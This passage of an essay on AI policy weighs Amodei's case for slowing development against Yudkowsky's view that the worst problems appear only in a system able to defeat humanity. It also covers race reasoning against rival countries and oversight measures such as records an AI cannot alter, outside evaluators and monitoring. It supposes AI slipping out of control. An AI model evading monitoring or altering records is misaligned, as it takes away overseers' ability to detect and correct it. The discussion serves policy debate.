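The damage Amodei describes would be enormous, but people would recover from it. He could accept that every AI failure will be survivable and still want to slow down, so that people have time to learn from one before the next arrives. But his argument depends on lessons from current models applying to later, more dangerous ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Yudkowsky is right that the most serious problems will appear only in a system able to defeat humanity, developers could spend that extra time studying the wrong things.

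In his remark, Trump also treats a loss as final, but he means losing to another country. Amodei shares this concern, which is partly why he won't support a complete stop. Winning would protect a country from its rivals' AI, but only if its own AI did what the country wanted. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of losing control and a 30 per cent chance that a hostile rival would otherwise win could reasonably choose to race. If the two figures were reversed, the same reasoning would favour slowing down, even though the rival might not slow down too.

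Some measures are worth having whichever of these positions is right. Records that an AI can't alter help investigators explain a survivable failure, and they might also reveal a dangerous system before it is strong enough to win. The same is true of outside evaluators and constant monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which is a small burden even if AI turns out to be a normal technology.
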